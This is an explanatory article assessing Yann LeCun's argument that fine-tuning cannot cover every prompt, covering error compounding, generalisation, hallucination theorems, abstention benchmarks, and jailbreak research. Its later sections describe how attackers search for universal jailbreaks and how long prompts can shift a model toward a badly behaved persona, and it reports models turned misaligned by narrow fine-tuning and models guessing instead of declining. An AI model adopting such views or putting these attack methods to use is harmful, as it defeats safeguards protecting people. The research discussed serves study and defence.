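# Yann LeCun's argument that fine-tuning cannot cover every prompt

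## What LeCun said and how the argument runs

Yann LeCun is a New York University professor and Turing Award winner who helped found modern deep learning. In March 2024, when he was also chief AI scientist at Meta, he argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a flaw that more training cannot remove. Developers can train a model to answer the questions most people ask, he said, but the remaining questions are too many to cover, and the model fails on them. He used this to explain hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers it was trained to refuse.

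An LLM is a neural network that processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first pre-train it on text (about 10^13 tokens, by the figure LeCun gave Fridman) to predict each token from the ones before it. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, the system draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, a process called "autoregressive" generation.

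A network with only this training continues text but does not yet answer people well. So developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples, typically a prompt (the text a user gives) paired with a good answer that a person wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a kind of fine-tuning, people rate the model's own answers instead of writing new ones. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the LLM towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, that the training maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

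### The exchange

The passage runs from about 1:06 to 1:11 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman asked why hallucinations happen and how far they are a fundamental flaw. LeCun started from the single token, which always has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. Fridman wondered whether the truth, being well represented in the training text, might pull the answer back. LeCun said no, and called the problem a struggle against the curse of dimensionality: the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so any collection of examples is sparse among them. Only then did he turn to fine-tuning. Laid out in order, the argument is this:

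1. Each token may take the answer out of the set of good answers, so long answers tend to drift.
2. Developers can correct the drift by fine-tuning the model on good answers to the questions people might ask.
3. People ask similar things, so this can cover perhaps 80% of their questions.
4. The prompts left over are far too many for any training set.
5. Given a prompt that is neither in the training set nor similar to anything in it, the model produces nonsense, and anyone who looks for such a prompt can break the model.
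6. The system therefore ends up as "a giant lookup table", a stored list of questions and answers, when what people want is a system that can reason and plan.

The first step is about the length of answers, and the others are mostly about the variety of prompts. The two parts are less closely connected than they sound on the podcast. Even if errors never accumulated, a model could still get an unfamiliar question wrong in its first sentence, and steps 3 to 5 would be unaffected. The first step gives a reason to expect failure by default on prompts that fine-tuning has not covered.

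### The formula

If every token has the same probability *e* of taking the answer out of the correct set, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is still correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* = 0.001, that probability is 37% at 1,000 tokens and below 1% at 5,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the half-life, the length at which the probability falls to one half, as roughly log 2 / *e*. This is about 700 tokens at this error rate and 70 at an error rate of 1%.

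LeCun had been showing this formula for a year. It was in his slides for *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, an NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness debate on 24 March 2023. In posts on X from that time, reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs inevitably err"), he wrote that training can make *e* smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. RLHF "may reduce e", he wrote, but token production stays autoregressive and so subject to exponential divergence. He showed the formula again in the same month as the podcast, in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), where he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he made the same case in September 2025.

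Neither the posts nor the Harvard slide mentions independence. On the podcast, LeCun brought it up unprompted and called it "a very strong assumption". Summaries of his argument tend to omit this caveat. In the 2025 Hacker News post *Any insider takes on Yann LeCun's push against current architectures?*, vessenes summarised him as believing that LLMs will never fix hallucinations, because the choice of tokens leads to runaway errors that mathematically cannot be damped. That is a fair summary of the slides but a poor one of the podcast, where LeCun presents the exponential drift as conditional and immediately adds that fine-tuning is how you correct for it.

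### Can an answer recover?

Miranda lists three assumptions: that *e* is constant, that errors are independent, and that they are unrecoverable. Independence is probably not the one to worry about. If *e* at each position is the chance of leaving the correct set, given that the answer has stayed inside it so far, then the chance of staying inside to the end is the product of all the (1 − *e*) terms, even if errors are not independent. As the answer gets longer, this product goes to zero if *e* stays above some fixed positive value, but need not if *e* shrinks quickly enough.

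The argument depends more on the third assumption, that later tokens never undo an earlier error, and this assumption does not always hold. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical treatment of the same decay, has to state it as an explicit condition. As Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues recount in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected on the forum LessWrong in 2023 that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, revise it and end up right, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise.

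Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, tried a small case by hand. He gave a Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". In some runs the model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook, and in others it continued as if Zuckerberg ran Apple.

The formula still holds if a false start followed by a correction counts as a good answer, but *e* then becomes the chance of a mistake that stays uncorrected. That is smaller than the chance of a mistake, and nobody can infer it from how often a model makes mistakes. The alternative is to model recovery directly, as Miranda proposes, with a chain that moves between "on track" and "off track". If *e* is again 0.001 and the chance of getting back on track is 1% per token, the probability of being on track settles at 0.01 / 0.011, or about 91%, however long the answer runs.

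Arbuzov and colleagues also dispute the formula. They argue that only about 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context and can derail an answer, while the rest are nearly safe. But if that share stays fixed, at 9% for example, the number of these tokens still grows in proportion to length, so the probability of a correct answer still decays exponentially, only more slowly. The decay stops being exponential only if these tokens become rarer as the text gets longer, which they propose as a hypothesis but have not measured.

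### What measurements of long outputs show

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, began with LeCun's two simplifications, that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate and that models don't correct themselves, and then tested what happens without them. They gave models a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to five-letter words, named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models were given the knowledge and the plan they needed, so only the execution could go wrong.

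When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, nearly all of them got the first step right. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the chat history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. So errors are not independent. Here, earlier errors make later ones more likely, so the results are worse than LeCun's formula predicts.

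The result reversed with "thinking" models. These are still autoregressive LLMs, which write one token after another, but developers train them by reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before they answer. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could carry out no more than six. GPT-5 reached 2,176, and Claude 4 Sonnet came second with 432. If the formula held, GPT-5's figure would imply an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

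*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) directly tested how often models recover from errors by planting mistakes in their written reasoning on mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B, a small thinking model, openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on one problem set and 81.9% on a harder one. In a further 20.1% and 10.8% of cases, respectively, its final answer was right even though the planted error remained in its reasoning.

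Other results are less favorable. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models that had made at least one detected slip reached the right answer 23% of the time on a set of visual puzzles and 46% on a test of visual mathematics. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four small open models without this kind of training mostly failed to notice their own errors while reasoning, and solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error was pointed out to them. Supervised fine-tuning alone does not teach models to recover from errors either. The Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model drifting further from its training data as its answers get longer.

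The evidence from agents, which are LLMs that carry out a task through many actions, is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human explained their results well. This is LeCun's curve with minutes in place of tokens. Ord later withdrew the model. In his newer analysis, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, the chance of failure falls as the agent gets further into the task, so agents do better on long tasks than the constant rate predicts.

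*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) is the best recent evidence for LeCun's argument. The exponential curve fitted 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and an agent that had made one error rarely recovered. But the nine models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were all well behind the frontier when the study came out in September 2026. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models through 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. On software engineering, the average score, with credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Accumulating errors are a poor explanation for the document processing scores, which were almost as low on the shortest tasks as on the longest.

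Another option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its errors from outside. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had LLMs solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, their program sampled answers until one led every other by a set number of votes. If a single vote is right 99% of the time, a four-vote lead reduces the error rate to about one in 100 million per move. The method requires a task that splits into small steps on which the right answer is also the most common one, and many questions don't meet these conditions.

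So the first step does not hold for every model that writes one token at a time. It fits models that answer without reasoning fairly well, and if anything understates how badly they do.

### Which prompts?

The rest of the argument depends on whether one counts all possible prompts or only the questions people actually ask. LeCun said that the prompts used in training are "a tiny, tiny, tiny subset of all possible prompts", which is true. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^94 different prompts of 20 tokens, and a training text of 10^13 tokens contains at most 10^13 of them, or one in 10^81. But nearly all of the possible prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever type. The 80% in step 3 is a share of the questions people ask, and a model could cover most of those while covering practically none of the possible prompts.

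Fridman pressed LeCun on this gap. He asked whether LeCun meant that exact prompt or one that differs in many ways. LeCun answered with jailbreaks that add a random-looking sequence of characters to the prompt. Fridman objected that this is outside what the system is designed for, and asked about reasonably grammatical sentences. LeCun then gave the example of an English question with a few words translated into another language, which he said can turn a fine answer into nonsense. Fridman then asked directly what fraction of the prompts that humans are likely to write will break the system.

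LeCun said that there is a long tail, meaning very many prompts that are each rare but together make up a large share of what people ask, and that developers can fine-tune for "the 80% or whatever". The number is clearly offhand. Taken literally and combined with step 5, it would mean that one question in five gets a nonsensical answer, but LeCun did not draw that conclusion.

LeCun said the model fails on prompts outside the training set, adding in passing "or things that are similar", and much of his argument depends on how broadly "similar" is meant. If it means a light rewording, the lookup table is a fair description. If it includes any question that calls for the same knowledge or skill, most of the tail may already be covered, and the set LeCun calls uncovered would be much smaller and stranger. Settling this question of generalisation requires evidence about models, which a count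 of possible strings doesn't provide. That count matters more for jailbreaks, because an attacker can choose any string.

### RLHF, and the argument two years on

In these five minutes LeCun says "fine tune" and never mentions RLHF. He brings it up later, at about 1:23, as an example of training that contrasts good answers with bad ones, and complains that the number of bad answers one would have to show is gigantic when the space of answers is large. This is also a coverage problem, but it concerns answers instead of prompts. At 1:32 Fridman asks why RLHF works so well, and LeCun credits human feedback with the "transformational effect" on LLMs, while noting that some of it is plain supervised training. He would rather use the reward model to plan an answer than to fine-tune the system. Anyone who quotes him as saying that RLHF in particular cannot cover the long tail is combining two parts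 of the conversation, though his 2023 posts suggest that he would not object much.

LeCun restated the argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), in the Winter/Spring 2026 issue of the journal *Daedalus*. It discusses three limitations of LLMs, and the long tail is part of the third. LeCun says developers fine-tune for common questions, but there is "always a long tail of other questions and prompts not in your training set". On those, he says, a system that had seemed smart suddenly looks stupid, because nobody trained it for that particular version of the question.

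In this version, LeCun argues from cost and doesn't use the formula. Experts have to write the answers, which becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions widens. He also now limits some of his criticism to "pure" LLMs, which he distinguishes from systems that generate many candidate answers and have a second network pick the best. He accepts that a computer can run or check the output when it is a program or a mathematical proof. Developers can train a model on such questions without paying an expert for each answer, so the cost argument applies mainly to the part of the tail where only a person can tell a good answer from a bad one.

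## Ordinary questions that training did not cover

In his fifth step, LeCun infers that a model will produce nonsense when its training did not cover a prompt. For people who are not trying to break the model, whether that happens depends on what they ask for. Some behaviour follows a rule, and a model that has learned the rule can apply it to a prompt unlike any in its training. Other questions ask for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala (2023) distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones in this way in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their example of a systematic fact is 572 < 120523, which a model can get right without having seen that pair of numbers.

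### Outside the training data

Three years before the podcast, LeCun co-wrote *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), a paper on what it means for an input to lie outside the training data. In its definition, a model interpolates when a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training examples, and extrapolates otherwise. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many researchers assumed that networks do well because they interpolate.

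The paper argues that above about 100 dimensions, new points practically never fall inside the hull of the training points. For points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions, a new point is likely to fall inside only if the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(*d*/2) / *d*. At 100 dimensions that is about 10^13 points, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. The paper also tests real images from ImageNet, a standard photo collection, using the internal representation of a trained network. With only 30 of the representation's 512 dimensions, 1% of the test images fell inside the hull. The paper concludes that the models people use are all extrapolating, often with superhuman results, and that extrapolation is therefore "not an indicator of generalization performances".

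On the podcast LeCun used the same curse of dimensionality to argue that models fail. The two positions are compatible only if something more than sparse coverage causes the failure. The obvious candidate is distance from the training examples, since an input can lie outside their hull and still be close to some of them. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) raises a related objection, that real images occupy a surface of far fewer dimensions than their pixels suggest. Balestriero and his co-authors had already shown that such a surface doesn't bring new points inside the hull if it is curved. Both sides can be right, because whether a point lies inside the hull is a poor measure of how similar it is to the training examples. None of this is evidence that language models generalise well.

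### Behaviour that carries over

An early test with text used InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, then used ratings of answers to 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on a further 31,000. They tested the result on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

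More than 96% of the fine-tuning data was in English, and tasks involving code were very rare. The model could still summarise code, answer questions about it, and sometimes follow instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could do these things too but needed more careful prompting, so fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to follow instructions in general. The results in other languages are relevant to LeCun's example of a partly translated question, but Ouyang and colleagues tested other languages informally and give no success rate, so the model may have failed often.

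How well the training examples covered customers' requests still mattered. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two academic collections, FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT, which was trained on only tens of thousands of examples, to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The academic collections leaned towards tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification, while 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

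In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta, LeCun's own company, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. Raters found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts. The researchers also graded 50 answers themselves. Only seven of those prompts had no loosely related training example, so they added 13 more such prompts to make 20. The model failed on 20% of these unrelated prompts, compared with 12% of the original 50, and gave excellent answers to 45%, compared with 50%. The decline is modest, and with samples this small it could be chance.

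Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it what style to answer in. If so, LeCun is counting the wrong examples, because the model may still draw on its 10^13 tokens of pre-training text to answer a question missing from the fine-tuning set. But *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that a small Llama 3 model tuned on LIMA's examples did far worse at school mathematics and multi-step questions than versions tuned on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. A thousand varied examples can apparently teach a chat style that carries over widely, but they don't bring out every skill.

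### Carry-over can also do harm

The clearest evidence against the lookup table comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also began to answer unrelated questions differently, claiming for instance that AIs should enslave humans. On a chosen set of questions that had nothing to do with code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this "emergent misalignment".

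Adding entries about code to a lookup table would not change its other entries. In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not make the model misaligned on other subjects, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Since the code was the same, Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the apparent intent behind it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also reports broad misalignment after fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with subtly wrong advice causing slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

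So developers can influence answers to prompts they never covered, including in ways they did not intend. This problem differs from LeCun's worry that training doesn't affect answers to rare prompts, because here a flaw in a narrow set of examples did affect them.

Similarity to the training data still mattered. Betley and colleagues got more misaligned answers when they asked for replies in the form of code, which resembled the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the problem, so that a model behaves well on ordinary questions but badly when the prompt looks like its training data. A developer who tested only normal conversation could miss this. In the paper's tests, placing a coding template before an unrelated question was one of the most reliable ways to trigger GPT-4o's bad behaviour.

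### Unpublished problems

The models in these experiments are old by late 2026. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research calculations in theoretical physics whose answers, as far as they knew, were not publicly available. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, a current model working as an agent that could write and run programs, got 49 right with web search and 46 without it. Several of its answers looked wrong until the physicists who had set the problems found mistakes in their own solutions.

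Many of the problems change a calculation from a recent paper so that nobody can copy the answer. One concerns a black hole-like object in four dimensions, while the published calculation was in five. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. This is how one would expect a lookup table to fail, by returning the nearest entry even though it doesn't match the problem. GPT-6 Astra adapted the formulas to four dimensions. LeCun's description therefore fits some current models on this problem, but not the strongest.

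Chandra and colleagues infer from scores obtained without web search that the best models have memorised much of the physics literature. Memory clearly helps, but it doesn't supply the changed calculation. The researchers ran each model only once per condition. They also cannot rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI on their solutions. The problems call for known techniques and have definite answers.

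The result is evidence against the claim that LLMs fail on anything they have not seen, but its bearing on LeCun's claim about fine-tuning is less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Such models learn from problems whose answers a computer can check, and reason at length before answering, so the result shows little about what fine-tuning on human-written answers could achieve alone.

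A rule can also fail to carry over. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. The researchers mainly blame the fact that models process text as tokens instead of letters, but they also list prompts far from the training data as a separate source of error, such as the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. LeCun is right that such failures exist, but the evidence doesn't support treating them as the normal result of an unfamiliar question.

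### Facts that appear once

A model cannot work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning, and for such questions a theorem supports LeCun's pessimism. Kalai and Vempala proved the first version, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know".

Suppose the pre-training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 20% are about someone whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing can be used to estimate from this share that about 20% of the birthday statements in new text will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text at all. A model's errors about birthdays come mainly from these missing people, rather than from the people whose birthdays appear once.

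The argument also relies on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards the model for matching the text. Roughly speaking, a calibrated model states birthdays for unfamiliar people about as often as real text does. It gets nearly all of them wrong because it has no information about them, so its overall error rate on birthdays is at least about 20%.

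In full, the theorem says that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model is from calibration. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With the numbers above and perfect calibration, the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can get close to this floor.

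A wider argument by Kalai and colleagues explains why a model can avoid such errors on questions governed by rules. It involves a judge who sees an even mix of true statements and random errors and has to tell which is which. They prove that when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about twice the judge's. On unseen birthdays the judge can only guess and is wrong half the time, so the model is almost always wrong. On spelling a good judge is rarely wrong, so the model's minimum error rate is close to zero.

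It also disappears for facts that many documents repeat, such as the capitals of countries. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about published articles, whose titles usually appear in several places. Something else must cause models to invent references, perhaps a network too small to store every title.

They reject LeCun's explanation that token-by-token generation causes the errors, at least as a statistical matter. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so learning to predict each next token is the same task as learning to predict whole documents. A calibrated model that produced entire answers at once would have the same minimum error rate.

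The evidence on fine-tuning, though, partly supports LeCun. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new facts first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Web search is a more promising way to supply rare facts because the model does not have to memorise them, but some facts are not online and some searches fail.

### Declining to answer

Kalai and colleagues do not think that hallucination is inevitable. Their lower bound on hallucination applies to calibrated models, and later training can make a model less calibrated. They describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know." This is very close to the lookup table that LeCun complained about, and someone whose question it doesn't cover still gets no answer.

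Models often guess instead, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare them. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, with 24% right to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and did not answer the other 52%.

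Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a mistake in the question itself. If a mistake loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version published in *Nature*.

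*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that all four models declined more often as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. Under the two strictest rules, each scored lower than a system that declined every question. The paper also reports that open models react mainly to the wording. Telling them how to decline raised their average rate of declining from 20% to 91%, while raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% barely changed it.

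Allowing a model to decline does help with rare questions. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that the model invented fewer references for every kind of topic when the prompt allowed it to abstain, with the largest drop for real but obscure topics.

### Hallucination rates in late 2026

The best models now decline to answer far more often than they used to. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests them on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. It adds points for right answers, subtracts points for wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 54, even though the firm had removed questions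 that had become too easy.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score is only 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, and Carbon to about 5%. Carbon would have got only about 59% right, so it made fewer errors by declining more questions. The firm chose hard questions, so none of these figures measures how often models get everyday questions wrong.

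A model can abstain often without abstaining on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with the option to abstain. GPT-6 Astra abstained on 63% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 0.2%. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one should have made the models abstain much more often, but it raised the abstention rate by only 5 percentage points on average.

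*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) deleted the right option from multiple-choice questions and told eleven models that they could answer "none". The models still chose a wrong option between 12% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model.

A model can decline to explain something and still make false statements in the same reply. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist. The researchers read 64 replies in which a model had declined to explain the concept. In 23 of them, the model went on to make specific claims about related concepts, and in 11 of those 23 replies, at least one claim was wrong or referred to something else that doesn't exist.

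## Jailbreaks: people who search for the uncovered prompts

Unlike users who want a true answer to an obscure question and get a false one, some people deliberately look for prompts that make a model misbehave, and good average behaviour doesn't stop them.

Suppose a model gives forbidden help in response to one prompt in a million. A person who asks it a thousand ordinary questions has a 0.1% chance of seeing this. A program that sends 700,000 random prompts has about an even chance, and an attacker can do much better than random by building on attempts that come close. The attacker gains most from a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests, because the search has to succeed only once and anyone can copy the result. LeCun's count of possible prompts matters here because the search can also include gibberish that no ordinary user would type.

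### Strange prompts, competent answers

In LeCun's account, an unfamiliar prompt makes the model produce nonsense, but an attacker who wants instructions for a weapon needs correct ones. A jailbreak is dangerous when the model's knowledge carries over to the unfamiliar prompt but its training to refuse does not.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in 2023 that safety training generalises less widely than capability, because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than the examples that teach a model to refuse. A model may therefore be able to answer a harmful request written in a form that its safety training never included. If they are right, fine-tuning does leave the gaps LeCun describes, but the model can still respond competently to prompts that fall in them.

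Measurements give some support to both accounts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how much two jailbreaks that disguise requests and answers impair a model's ability. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32% with the other, where guessing would get 25%. Unusual prompts can therefore make a model much less accurate, as LeCun would expect, but they don't always do so. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models attacked with the universal jailbreaks that its testers found gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would.

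### A theorem about long prompts

Fine-tuning usually makes bad behaviour rare without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, rarity is little protection against a long enough prompt. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts:

P = *α* P₋ + (1 − *α*) P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and *α* is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. One can think of the parts as two kinds of writer in the training text. The prompt is evidence about which kind is writing, so it shifts the weights.

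By Bayes' rule, a sentence that is four times as likely to come from the bad part as from the good part multiplies the odds of the bad part by four. If *α* is one in a million and the prompt consists entirely of such sentences, the odds grow by a factor of 4^10, or 1,048,576, after ten sentences, so they are about even. After 15, they are about 1,000 to 1. If better fine-tuning makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, the attacker needs only five more sentences to reach the same odds.

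In general, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

Here *β* is a lower limit on how much each sentence from the bad part adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and *ε* is how close the model's average score must come to the level of the bad part. In the example above, *β* is log 4, and getting within 0.1 of that level (*ε* = 0.1) takes 13 sentences.

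They also tried this on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model from Meta. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly on a trait such as agreeableness and used its text as the prompt. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences. Starting the prompt with an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They roughly estimated that *α* was below one in 60 million for the Llama family, much lower than in the example, but each sentence multiplied the odds by roughly 150 or more.

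In a model that had no safety training, *β* was about five times smaller than in the RLHF model. RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture.

The theorem applies only if the bad part of the model keeps behaving badly whatever the prompt, and if further sentences continue to distinguish it from the other part. A model that produces a bad sentence once in a million times, regardless of what came before, has a nonzero chance of bad behaviour, but no prompt can raise that chance. The theorem is about consistent behaviour, like that of a character that the right text can evoke. The Llama experiments suggest that some traits work like this, but they did not test the knowledge of weapons that worries developers most.

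If the assumptions hold, the result supports LeCun's conclusion without using his reason for it. The prompt can consist of ordinary sentences of the kind that the bad part learned from, so it doesn't have to be unlike the training data.

The theorem gives the length of a prompt that works, but not how hard it is to find one. Wolf and colleagues could build theirs easily because they had a copy of Llama to fine-tune, whereas someone attacking a closed model has to search without access to its weights. They acknowledge that limiting the length of prompts could also help prevent jailbreaks.

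The theorem also mostly leaves out safeguards outside the model. One version does include a perfect judge, which picks the best behaved of *n* answers written by the system. This adds only log *n* inside the brackets, so with a thousand answers the attacker in the worked example would need just five more sentences. Once nearly every answer is bad, the best of a thousand is likely to be bad as well. But this judge has to choose one of the answers, and the theorem doesn't cover a judge that can reject them all.

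### A second system that checks the exchange

Developers now rely on safeguard classifiers for the most dangerous topics. These are separate models that read prompts and answers and block harmful ones, so the main model no longer has to handle every prompt correctly by itself.

The classifier's training examples can't cover everything either. Its task is much narrower, though, and it can inspect the answer. An attacker can ask for the same recipe in endless ways, but the answer has to contain the recipe in some form the attacker can use.

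Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of what is allowed and what isn't. The list allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude helps turn the list into many example prompts and answers, which Anthropic then varies, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. This avoids much of the cost that LeCun complains about, because no expert has to write each example.

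Anthropic tried 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and increased compute use by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

People did better than the machine-written prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make its system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and nobody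 updated the classifiers during the week.

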